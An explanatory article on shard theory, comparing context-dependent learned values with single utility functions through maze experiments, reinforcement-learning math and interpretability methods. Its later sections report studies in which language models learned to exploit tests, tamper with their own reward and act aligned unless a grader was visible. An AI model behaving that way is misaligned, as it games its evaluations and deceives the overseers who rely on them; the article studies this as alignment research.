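# Shard theory: contextual values in trained agents and what interpretability should find

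## Background: trained agents, utility functions and looking inside a network

Shard theory is a view about what a trained agent's values consist of. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as part of work on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They hold that an agent trained by trial and reward ends up with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each of which activates in certain contexts. In the older picture, an advanced agent has one utility function, a fixed scoring of outcomes that is the same in every context. The two pictures lead to different expectations about how an agent will behave in situations its training never covered and what researchers should find inside its network.

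A maze experiment illustrates the disagreement. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to steer a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers later moved it to random places, the mouse still ran to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another network from the same project, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at that corner. This mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and ignored it for the corner in others. Its route through any single maze is consistent with the agent having either one odd goal, something like "the cheese if it is close, otherwise the corner", or two goals, with features of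 the maze determining which one it pursues.

### How reinforcement learning shapes an agent

The designers trained the mouse with reinforcement learning. An agent's policy is a rule that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each possible action. The mouse's policy is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The designers wrote a reward function, which outputs a number when some event occurs, here when the mouse reaches the cheese. At first the mouse moved more or less at random. After each batch of attempts, a training algorithm changed the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations.

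In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, the change to the weights $\theta$ after the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size, $G$ is the total reward that followed, and the last term is the direction in which to push the weights to make $a$ more probable in $s$. Suppose the policy at some fork gives left and right a 50% chance each, the mouse goes right, and a reward of 1 follows. If the policy has one adjustable score per direction and the step size is 0.4, the update lifts the probability of going right to about 60%.

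Reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier on the change. The formula doesn't write a description of the reward into the network, and Turner built an argument on that fact in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever in the robot's network led to the trash going in the can, such as recognising trash, reaching for it and carrying it. They need not produce a robot that cares about the button. Turner first wrote that "reward reinforces the computations that came before it", but withdrew this in November 2022 as untrue in general for these algorithms. The corrected wording is that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. It is still a fair first approximation to say that rewarded computations become more likely to run again.

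### Goal misgeneralization

During the mouse's training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not favour the goal the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal. They distinguish the intended objective, the reward function $R$, from the behavioural objective, a different reward function $R'$ that the agent appears to optimise. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$, that it comes from a goal-directed agent or that it comes from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if reward is low in the new environment and yet, on average, the path is more probable under the agent explanation, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

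They found the same pattern in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that the agent had learned to move right because training hadn't distinguished this from getting the coin.

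*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition, which requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour there fit some other goal. The agent need not have any internal representation of a goal. One of the paper's examples bears directly on contextual values. An agent in a grid world collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against the monsters that chase it. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters had died, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, but less single-mindedly than an agent that always prefers shields would have, so it had partly learned the context-dependent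 policy.

Both definitions concern behaviour, so neither determines whether an agent has one odd goal or two ordinary ones. An agent can behave as if it optimises $R'$ whatever its network contains.

### Utility functions, and why they became the standard model

A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent weighs each outcome's utility by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the expected utility of an act $A$ as

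$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$. An expected utility maximiser takes the act with the highest total. Suppose a mouse of this kind stands at a fork with limited time, and that failing to arrive anywhere is worth 0:

| Option | Utility if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the cheese | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
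| Head for the corner | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Stay put | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The mouse heads for the cheese. If the cheese is moved further away, so that the chance of reaching it in time drops to 0.3, its expected utility falls to 3.0 and the mouse heads for the corner, although the utilities haven't changed. So if a mouse sometimes chooses the cheese and sometimes the corner, that alone doesn't show that it lacks a single utility function. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the original table, raising the corner's utility from 4 to 6 leaves cheese as the favourite outcome but gives the corner an expected utility of 5.4, so the mouse chooses the corner instead. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change any choice.

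A reward function also attaches numbers to events, but the designers use it to change the agent during training. A utility function describes what the trained agent prefers.

Many writers on alignment came to treat expected utility maximisation as the natural model of an advanced AI because inconsistent preferences can lead an agent to make self-defeating choices. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, gives the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. No set of numbers assigned to the three pizzas can match these preferences, and the diner ends up worse off by their own standards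 as a result. Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) had already applied this reasoning to machines. Omohundro argued that markets and natural selection remove only the irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible vulnerability and remove it, and would in the limit act as an expected utility maximiser.

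*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the argument's first step. The best-known result in this area, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, states that an agent's preferences fit some expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It contains nothing about exploitation or loss. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent with gaps in its preferences violates completeness, but it can avoid exploitation by never picking an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. The objection succeeds against the claim that mathematics alone forces capable agents to act as expected utility maximisers. It does not rule out the weaker claim, made in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), that there is a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence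 in systems that are already somewhat goal-directed.

Even the strong version of the argument is only about an agent's choices. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as a fixed budget allows. The administrator must act as if each life had a consistent price in dollars, but may never have thought of a figure. Similarly, an agent's choices could be perfectly coherent without a utility function being stored anywhere inside it. Finding out whether it has one requires evidence other than its choices.

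### Tools for looking inside

Interpretability research tries to work out how the numbers inside a network produce its outputs. These numbers include the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and the activations, which the network computes anew for each input. Researchers usually treat a set of activations as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for directions in that space that correspond to recognisable concepts, or features.

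A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out part of its computation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the term first meant connections between features, and later work widened it to include connections between larger components.

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. For activations $h$ it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where the researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on examples with known answers. For example, a researcher could record the activations from a thousand mazes, fit a probe to predict the cheese's column, and test it on new mazes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with an influential early use of the method. It also warns that a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that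 no linear formula can extract.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one maze, runs it on a second maze with the cheese elsewhere, and then repeats the first run while overwriting chosen activations with their values from the second run. If the mouse now heads for where the cheese was in the second maze, those activations help steer it. When the researcher picks the second maze at random, the procedure is called resampling.

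A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations to change its behaviour without retraining. Researchers often compute one by subtracting the activations on one input from those on another, for example the activations on a maze without cheese from those on the same maze with cheese.

### Information that a network holds and information that it uses

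A probe shows that information is present in a network's activations but, unlike patching and steering, does not show that the network uses it.

A probe can recover a value from an activation that has no effect on a network's output. The supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, computes the activations $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and outputs a copy of the second activation. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Probes recover $i+j$ perfectly from the first activation and $k$ perfectly from the third, which could wrongly suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. But only changes to the second activation affect the output. Overwriting the 5 with 100, for example, leaves the output at 9.

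The same gap between what probes can read and what affects a model's output also appears, in both directions, in networks that were not designed to show it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for image patches containing objects influenced the model's answer, even though probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layer, probes read the count from those patches accurately, but altering the activations did not change the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features a probe relies on from those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while removing features that both relied on flipped the model's output far more often.

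A probe that locates the cheese would be weak evidence that the mouse has a cheese-seeking goal, because a network could represent the cheese's position without using it to choose where the mouse goes. It would be stronger evidence if changing the network's internal record of that position changed the mouse's path.

*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists the assumptions behind patching results, including that the patched components cover all the relevant pathways and that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that would otherwise stay inactive. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effects of steering also depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the inputs, and a vector that improves one behaviour may disturb another. A successful intervention therefore shows that some internal quantity can change behaviour.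 It is a further inference, usually reasonable but not guaranteed, that the same quantity produces the behaviour when the network runs without intervention.

### Where shard theory came from

The theory first appeared in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays that Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith began publishing in July 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. It was initially about people. The opening essay argues that humans are a neglected source of evidence about alignment, and the central one is titled "The shard theory of human values". A summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, is also titled *The Shard Theory of Human Values* and gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the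 decision to tell a joke. This creates an influence that nudges the person towards the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

Pope gave two reasons for the starting point in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The first was that anyone who wants AI to match human values ought to know what those values are. The second, more ambitious reason was that Pope wants to give AI its values by repeating, as far as possible, the process that forms them in people. He compared this to reproducing a painting without knowing which of its qualities matter. Having a person paint a copy might work better than photographing the original, because repainting repeats the process that made it and may preserve a texture that the camera misses. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a camera offers much finer control. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there, but replied that there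 is no working alternative to deep learning for building capable AI.

The plan assumes that brains and artificial networks learn in broadly similar ways. Pope described the main process in human learning as "basically loss minimization/reward signals". David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* makes the same assumption when it presents the theory as a research programme on how an agent's reinforcement history relates to the values it learns, with predictions for both people and artificial systems.

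## What a shard is and how reinforcement is said to build one

Pope and colleagues define a shard as a set of learned computations that stem from similar past reinforcement and influence decisions when certain contexts activate them. In their standard example, a baby's juice shard is everything in its brain that steers it towards juice because drinking juice has often been rewarding. A subshard is one component of a shard, such as the rule "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it".

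### Taking the definition apart

The context that activates a shard is the set of internal inputs reaching its circuits, which may differ from the outside situation. A baby's juice shard can activate in an empty room because the baby remembers juice, and can stay inactive when there is a juice pouch nearby that the baby hasn't noticed. This part of the definition alone excludes very little, since almost any circuit in a neural network responds more to some inputs than to others. It becomes informative only when combined with the prediction that a shard activates most strongly in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it.

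A shard must influence decisions, so circuits that only represent something are not shards. The baby's ability to recognise juice belongs to the shard only if it affects what the baby does. The decision can also be internal, such as what to think about next.

The most awkward part of the definition is that it groups computations by their past reinforcement without saying how similar that reinforcement has to be. Juice and milk both taste sweet, so the baby might have one shard for sweet drinks or a separate one for each. A finished network also contains no record of its training, and a circuit identical to a shard but written by hand would not count as one. Language models do most of their learning by predicting text, before any reinforcement learning starts, so the definition covers that learning only if "reinforcement" is read broadly. Turner holds in *Reward is not the optimization target*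 that a lesson similar to the one about reward applies to the updates from this kind of training.

Pope and Turner also use the word "value" more broadly than most people do. Turner describes values as the moment-to-moment internal tugs that steer thinking and action, so a craving that someone regrets is a value, just as honesty is. The claim that an agent has many values is therefore weaker than it sounds, since any agent with several learned habits would qualify.

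Shards range from reflexes to something close to a planner. A reflex produces the same response whenever its trigger appears. A more planner-like shard for staying healthy might lead a person to take a route that avoids the sweet shop, so that the craving for sweets never activates. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the behaviour adapts when it stops serving its supposed purpose. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* applies a similar test to current language models and describes many of their persistent faults as "reflex-like, not reward-pursuit-like". The faults continue even when a user makes clear they are unwelcome, whereas a model trying to please its user would behave differently.

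Pope and Turner add that a shard is a loose set of subshards, which may steer towards different futures. One part of the juice shard might make the baby snatch at a pouch and spill it, while another makes the baby carry the pouch to a parent who can open it. This is one reason not to treat a shard as a small agent with its own goal. Charles Foster, a co-author of the series, gives another. If we explain an agent's decisions by an inner agent consulting an inner evaluator, we still have to explain how the inner agent decides. The explanation must eventually reach parts that aren't agents, and Foster asks why it shouldn't start with them.

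### The juice example

Pope and colleagues use the example of a baby to show how simple reflexes could develop into something that looks like wanting juice. They assume the genome wires the brain to produce reward when the baby tastes sugar.

At first the baby waves its arms more or less at random. Eventually a hand closes on a pouch, some juice reaches the baby's mouth, and the sugar triggers reward. Learning then strengthens the link between seeing a pouch straight ahead and making a grabbing movement. The resulting reflex helps only when the pouch is visible and within reach.

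Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see, hear and feel next, and so builds a world model. This model can represent juice that is out of sight. Suppose it represents a pouch behind the baby, and the baby happens to turn around, finds the pouch and drinks. Reward then strengthens the link between "juice behind me" and turning around. Similar episodes add rules for crawling towards juice and for looking where it might be. These rules respond to different sights and sounds, but they all take the world model's concept of juice as an input.

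That shared input makes crude planning possible. Once the baby can imagine the result of an action before taking it, the thought of crawling to the kitchen leads the world model to predict juice. The predicted juice activates some of the circuits that real juice would, and those circuits push the baby towards the plan. Pope and Turner call such a push a bid. A different shard, built up by the comfort of being near a parent, might bid against the plan because it means leaving the room.

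A shard can also affect planning indirectly. If remembering the taste of juice has tended to lead to plans that ended with juice, reinforcement will make that memory more likely to come up in similar situations. This doesn't require foresight. A tactic that has never occurred is no more likely to appear than any other random one.

The theory does not specify how bids combine. Suppose the juice shard bids +3 for going to the kitchen, while the parent shard and a fear of the dark hallway each bid −2. If the planner adds the bids, the total is −1 and the baby stays. If the strongest bid wins, the baby goes. So the example explains how the influences might arise without predicting what the baby does when they conflict.

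### Why juice and not reward

When the sugar reward arrives, the baby's active concepts include juice, pouches and grabbing. The baby has no concept of its own reward circuitry, so it has no thoughts about reward that learning could strengthen. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner allows that if an adult ate pizza while thinking about their own reward circuitry, the reward would strengthen those thoughts, and the adult could come to care about reward itself.

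Turner argues against the idea that training by reward naturally produces a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Besides the argument about which thoughts are active, Turner argues that an agent would protect the values it already has. For example, a robot that already cares about putting trash in cans and understands what its reward button does can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons. It can also predict that less trash would then reach the cans, so it has a reason not to press.

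These arguments explain why an agent need not come to care about reward, but not what it will care about instead. For example, the sweet taste and the look of the pouch were as active in the baby's brain as the idea of juice. Turner concedes in a footnote that most people, unless they were very hungry, would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Turner expected values centred on reward to exist but stay secondary, because other values would form first.

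That expectation about order does not apply to language models, because they are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since withdrawn the argument from order for this reason. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

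An experiment at Anthropic tested the idea further. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large language model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. The trained model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Yet it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the researchers could get it to comply with requests it normally refused by telling it the task would be graded and making a grader visible.

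The result counts against Turner's expectation that reward would remain a minor motive, at least for models trained on tasks this easy to cheat on. It fits the broader theory much better, because the reward-seeking appears only when a grader is in view, as it should if a shard produces it. But a single goal that involves graders would produce the same behaviour.

### The formation argument

The reasoning behind the juice story applies to any agent trained by reward. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

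1. Each update strengthens the computations that ran before the reward.
2. In a given setting, many different computations lead to reward.
3. Nothing in the update picks out one objective for the agent to pursue.
4. Training therefore produces several influences on decisions, each strongest in the contexts where reward strengthened it.

Turner's correction of November 2022 already withdrew premise 1 as a general truth, and a policy small enough to work out by hand shows why. Suppose a robot decides whether to grab using two inputs. The input $x_1$ is 1 when trash is in view, and $x_2$ is 1 when the wall is blue; otherwise they are 0. The probability of grabbing, and the REINFORCE update after a grab followed by reward $G$, are

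$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}}, \qquad \Delta w_i = \alpha\, G\,(1-p)\,x_i$$

If the weight on trash is 1 and the weight on blue walls is 0, the robot has a 73% probability of grabbing the trash in a blue room. If it grabs the trash and receives a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 raises both weights by 0.27, even though the wall colour did not affect the decision. The update strengthens whatever was active and could have favoured the action, whether or not it did.

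The same calculation supports the idea that reinforcement is contextual. In a green room $x_2$ is 0, so the weight on blue walls doesn't change, while the weight on trash rises after every success. If the robot trains only in blue rooms, its tendency to grab comes to depend partly on blue walls. Blue walls then help trigger grabbing, but the robot isn't trying to make walls blue. Showing that reward strengthens certain connections therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent has acquired a goal.

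Experiments on language models suggest that what a model learns can depend on how it reached a rewarded answer, as well as on the answer itself. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner collected a model's solutions to coding problems while prompting it to exploit the tests. They then trained the model, without that prompt, on only the solutions that didn't exploit the tests, and it still became more likely to exploit tests. About half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them.

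Turner counts this as a success for the view that training strengthens the thinking behind an action. But the researchers trained the model on text that included the reasoning, so the result shows only that training on such reasoning affects later behaviour. It doesn't show that an update strengthens the hidden computation that produced the text, because strengthening a different computation may be the easiest way to make the same text more likely.

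The premise that many computations lead to reward has better support, at least for narrow training. Turner uses it to answer the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward and should therefore select for agents that want reward. When several things always accompany reward, as the cheese and the corner did in the first mouse's training, selecting for reward selects equally for each of them.

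Broader training removes many of these substitutes. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, argued in a critical summary of shard theory in December 2022 that fewer features stay perfectly correlated with reward as the range of tasks grows, so training increasingly favours pursuing reward directly. Turner's original essay had allowed for this possibility, and *Physics of RL* develops it in a mathematical toy model.

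As for premise 3, the update formula contains no description of an objective, but some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward. In value iteration, for example, a high reward in one state raises the estimated value of the states leading to it, then of the states leading to those, until the agent heads for the reward from anywhere. Turner replies that if such a guarantee applied to people, their learning algorithm could force them to cross the world for cocaine. The guarantee doesn't apply to people because the proofs assume that the agent explores everything, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

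A formula that doesn't specify an objective can still produce a network that has one. The network may have a built-in bias towards simple solutions, and a single general objective may be simpler than many separate rules. Training may also produce a network that learns from reward as it runs, and so pursues reward even though the outer algorithm doesn't represent reward as a goal. Premise 3 is therefore enough to reject the claim that an agent trained by reward must pursue one objective, but not to show that it won't.

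The conclusion also needs a qualification about influences that compete in the same context. Suppose a policy uses strategy A 60% of the time and strategy B 20% of the time, both earning a reward of 1, and fails with a reward of 0 the rest of the time. If the policy has one adjustable score per option, the average REINFORCE update to each score is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the option's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward, here 0.8. The push on A is 0.12 and the push on B is 0.04. A pulls ahead because the policy already used it more, although B is just as good. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to study how a model's starting point shapes what reinforcement learning strengthens. The pushes fade as failures become rare, so B need not disappear, but A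 will dominate. The formation argument therefore gives most reason to expect several strong influences when training rewards different things in different contexts.

### The analogy with humans

The juice story depends on Pope and Turner's assumptions that most of the cortex starts with more or less random wiring, and that it then learns both by predicting its inputs and by reinforcement. One argument for these assumptions is that people care about things that didn't exist when the human genome evolved, such as photographs of their own past.

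The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that many human values are substantially heritable, which is hard to reconcile with values being learned from a few crude rewards. Defenders reply that genes can affect values without storing them, for instance by changing how a region of the brain is initially wired. This reply preserves the claim that values are learned, but it complicates Pope's plan to repeat the human process in AI, because if small differences in initial wiring matter, engineers may have to copy those too.

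Shard theory could be right about AI even if it is wrong about people, since artificial networks start with less built in. The toy calculations above, for example, follow from the training algorithm alone. The analogy with people matters more for the claim that reward won't become an AI's main goal, because Turner's main evidence for it in 2022 was that people, who are trained by their own reward systems, mostly don't make reward their main goal.

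Turner also appeals to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing minds that aim at it. He uses evolution only as a counterexample to the rule that selecting for something produces agents that pursue it. One counterexample refutes the rule, however poorly evolution resembles AI training in other ways, so his argument is compatible with "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI", an essay in the series by Pope and colleagues.

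### Is the definition precise enough?

Chan's main complaint in 2022 was that shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Two researchers could therefore divide the same network into different shards and have no way to settle who was right. The theory's founders have also described shards in different ways. Pope has suggested that a trained system contains something like a continuous distribution of possible inner agents with different values, and that shards are the dense regions of that distribution. On that account, the boundaries between shards are a matter of degree. The account is also hard to reconcile with Foster's advice to explain agents by parts that aren't agents.

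In 2023 another critic added that the theory's informality made it hard to tell whether it conflicted with its rivals. Turner replied that the reasoning was informal but the predictions were clear enough to grade. For example, before the experiments on the maze network, Turner had predicted that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the top right corner, and that it would tend to search for cheese once near that corner.

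The reply answers the objection that shard theory predicts nothing, but it doesn't fully answer Chan. A correct prediction is evidence for a theory only to the extent that the theory led to it. If nobody else can derive the prediction from the definition of a shard, its success is partly due to Turner's general experience with neural networks. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, said this was the reason for starting the maze project, and reported progress towards a more mechanistic definition of a "shard-based agent". Turner has also acknowledged that calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

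The clearest advance since then concerns how training spreads a tendency that the reward doesn't target, and it leaves the notion of a shard as it was. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define a trait as anything that a scoring function $s$ can measure in a model's response, such as whether the response agrees with the user. Let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait, $T$, is then

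$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The second term covers changes in how a given response scores on the trait, and is zero if the trait depends only on the prompt and the response. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user, and an update makes these 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of agreeing responses rises from 50% to 60%.

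Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompts included a hint, a suggested answer that was right in a set share of cases, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The equation's estimates closely tracked this change. Following hints had coincided with correct answers often enough for training to strengthen it, much as one would expect from the formation argument.

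The equation holds for any process that makes some responses more likely and others less, so its success doesn't favour shard theory over a rival account of what the model learned. It applies equally to a model with a separate hint-following circuit and to one with a single objective that gives weight to hints. A trait is also easier to identify than a shard. Anyone with the scoring function can measure a trait from the model's responses, but finding a shard requires locating the computations that produce those responses.

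## How contextual values differ from one utility function

Imagine a mouse that goes to the cheese when its maze has grey walls and to the corner when the same maze has blue walls, although both places are equally easy to reach in either case. If the only outcomes are "reaches the cheese" and "reaches the corner", no utility function fits this mouse. Its choice in the grey maze requires the cheese to have the higher utility, and its choice in the blue maze requires the opposite. The contradiction disappears once the colour of the walls counts as part of the outcome:

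| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Cheese, grey walls | 1 |
| Corner, grey walls | 0 |
| Cheese, blue walls | 0 |
| Corner, blue walls | 1 |

A mouse that maximises this one fixed function makes the same choices in these mazes as a mouse with two contextual values.

### Every policy maximises something

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that works for any agent. Let $h$ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and define

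$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent's policy takes action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent's actual policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the agent maximises $U$ whatever it does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximises a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), AI researcher Richard Ngo found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it.

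One natural response is to restrict what counts as an outcome. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay sympathetic to contextual values, describes the rival view as the claim that an agent's decisions approximately maximise the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". Scoring only states of the world, rather than histories and actions, blocks Shah's recipe unless the state records everything the agent has done. It still allows the utilities in the table above, because wall colour is part of the state. We could also merge outcomes that differ only in ways no agent would plausibly care about. To exclude those utilities, we would then have to count wall colour as such a difference, but many people care what colour their walls are.

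So being able to describe a system as maximising a utility function doesn't settle anything. By Shah's recipe, a robot whose motors are driven by a random number generator maximises a utility function that favours its own movements. Yet if someone reaches for the power switch, the robot does nothing to stop them, whereas a machine that planned to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply. The two machines differ in their mechanism and in how they generalise, and shard theory has to differ from the older picture in the same two respects.

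The question about mechanism is whether the mouse's network scores outcomes the same way in both mazes or has two separate influences whose strengths depend on the wall colour. The table does not generalise to green walls, because someone would have to watch the mouse in a green maze before adding two more rows. A utility function explains an agent's behaviour only if fitting it in some situations predicts what the agent does in others.

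A single utility function also ranks outcomes across mazes, but the mouse's choices inside each maze don't determine that ranking. Suppose cheese in a grey maze is worth 10, the corner in a blue maze is worth 4, and the other two outcomes are worth 0. A mouse that maximised this function would go to the cheese in the grey maze and the corner in the blue one, and it would pick the grey maze if it could choose which to enter. If we swapped the 10 and the 4, it would make the same choices inside the mazes but enter the blue one. A mouse with contextual values need not have a settled ranking of the two mazes. Its choice at the entrance depends on which values are active there, and might change if someone repainted the entrance. A single utility function could fit this too if the outcomes included the entrance's colour, but it would then only record what the mouse did.

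### A model with contextual weights

A small model makes the difference exact. It is an illustration devised for this comparison and doesn't come from Pope or Turner. Let the probability that an agent takes action $a$ in context $x$ be

$$P(a \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\, v_i(a)\Big)$$

Here $v_i(a)$ is how much value $i$ favours action $a$, and $g_i(x)$ is how active that value is in context $x$. Their product is the value's bid for the action, and the action's total score is the sum of these bids. Adding the bids is an assumption of this model, since shard theory doesn't specify whether they add. The exponential turns total scores into probabilities, so the agent usually takes the action with the highest score.

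In a unified agent, every weight $g_i$ is constant, so the sum is one fixed scoring of actions, however many values went into it. In an agent with contextual values, the weights change with $x$.

Suppose the cheese value gives 2 to the cheese route and 0 to the corner route, and the corner value does the reverse. In the grey maze the cheese value has weight 1 and the corner value has weight 0.5, so the routes score 2 and 1, and the mouse goes to the cheese with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. In the blue maze the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, so the scores become 1 and 3, and the probability drops to 12%.

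The agent's preferences depend on the ratio between the weights. If blue walls doubled both weights to 2 and 1, the mouse would choose the cheese 88% of the time, which makes it more decisive without changing what it prefers. A context has to change the ratio before the agent stops looking like a more or less careful maximiser of one function.

The model has the same weakness as the utility function, because with free weights in every context it can fit any pattern of choices between two routes. It becomes informative when a few values have to account for many options. Add a third route, to a spot between the cheese and the corner, which each value favours at 1. The score of this route is always the average of the other two, so

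$$P(\text{middle}) = \sqrt{P(\text{cheese})\,P(\text{corner})}$$

in every context, whatever the weights are. In the grey maze the probabilities come to about 51% for the cheese, 19% for the corner and 31% for the middle. If the mouse violated this relation in a green maze, these two values could not explain its behaviour there. Shard theory also restricts the weights, since each should be highest in contexts like those of past reward.

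### Different facts and different weights

A unified agent also acts differently in different situations, as the mouse with fixed utilities did when its chance of reaching the cheese fell. In the model, such facts enter through $v_i(a)$. Suppose an obstacle cuts the chance of reaching the cheese to a quarter, so that the cheese value gives the cheese route only 0.5. With the grey maze's weights, the scores are now 0.5 and 1:

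| Situation | Chance that a unified mouse goes for the cheese | Chance that a contextual mouse goes for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Grey walls | 73% | 73% |
| Grey walls, cheese hard to reach | 38% | 38% |
| Blue walls, cheese easy to reach | 73% | 12% |

The two mice differ only in the last row. Shard theory's distinctive claim is that context can change the weights even when nothing that affects the payoffs has changed.

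The economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, formalise such cases by describing each choice with a set of available options $A$ and a frame $f$. The frame includes observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice. For the mouse, $A$ contains the cheese and the corner, and $f$ is the wall colour. The classical description would list everything the mouse picks from $A$ under at least one frame. Since that list contains both options, the mouse looks indifferent between them. Salant and Rubinstein identify when an ordinary ranking of options can reproduce such lists. They also show that the lists omit information economic models need. The mouse's list omits the fact that wall colour predicts its choice.

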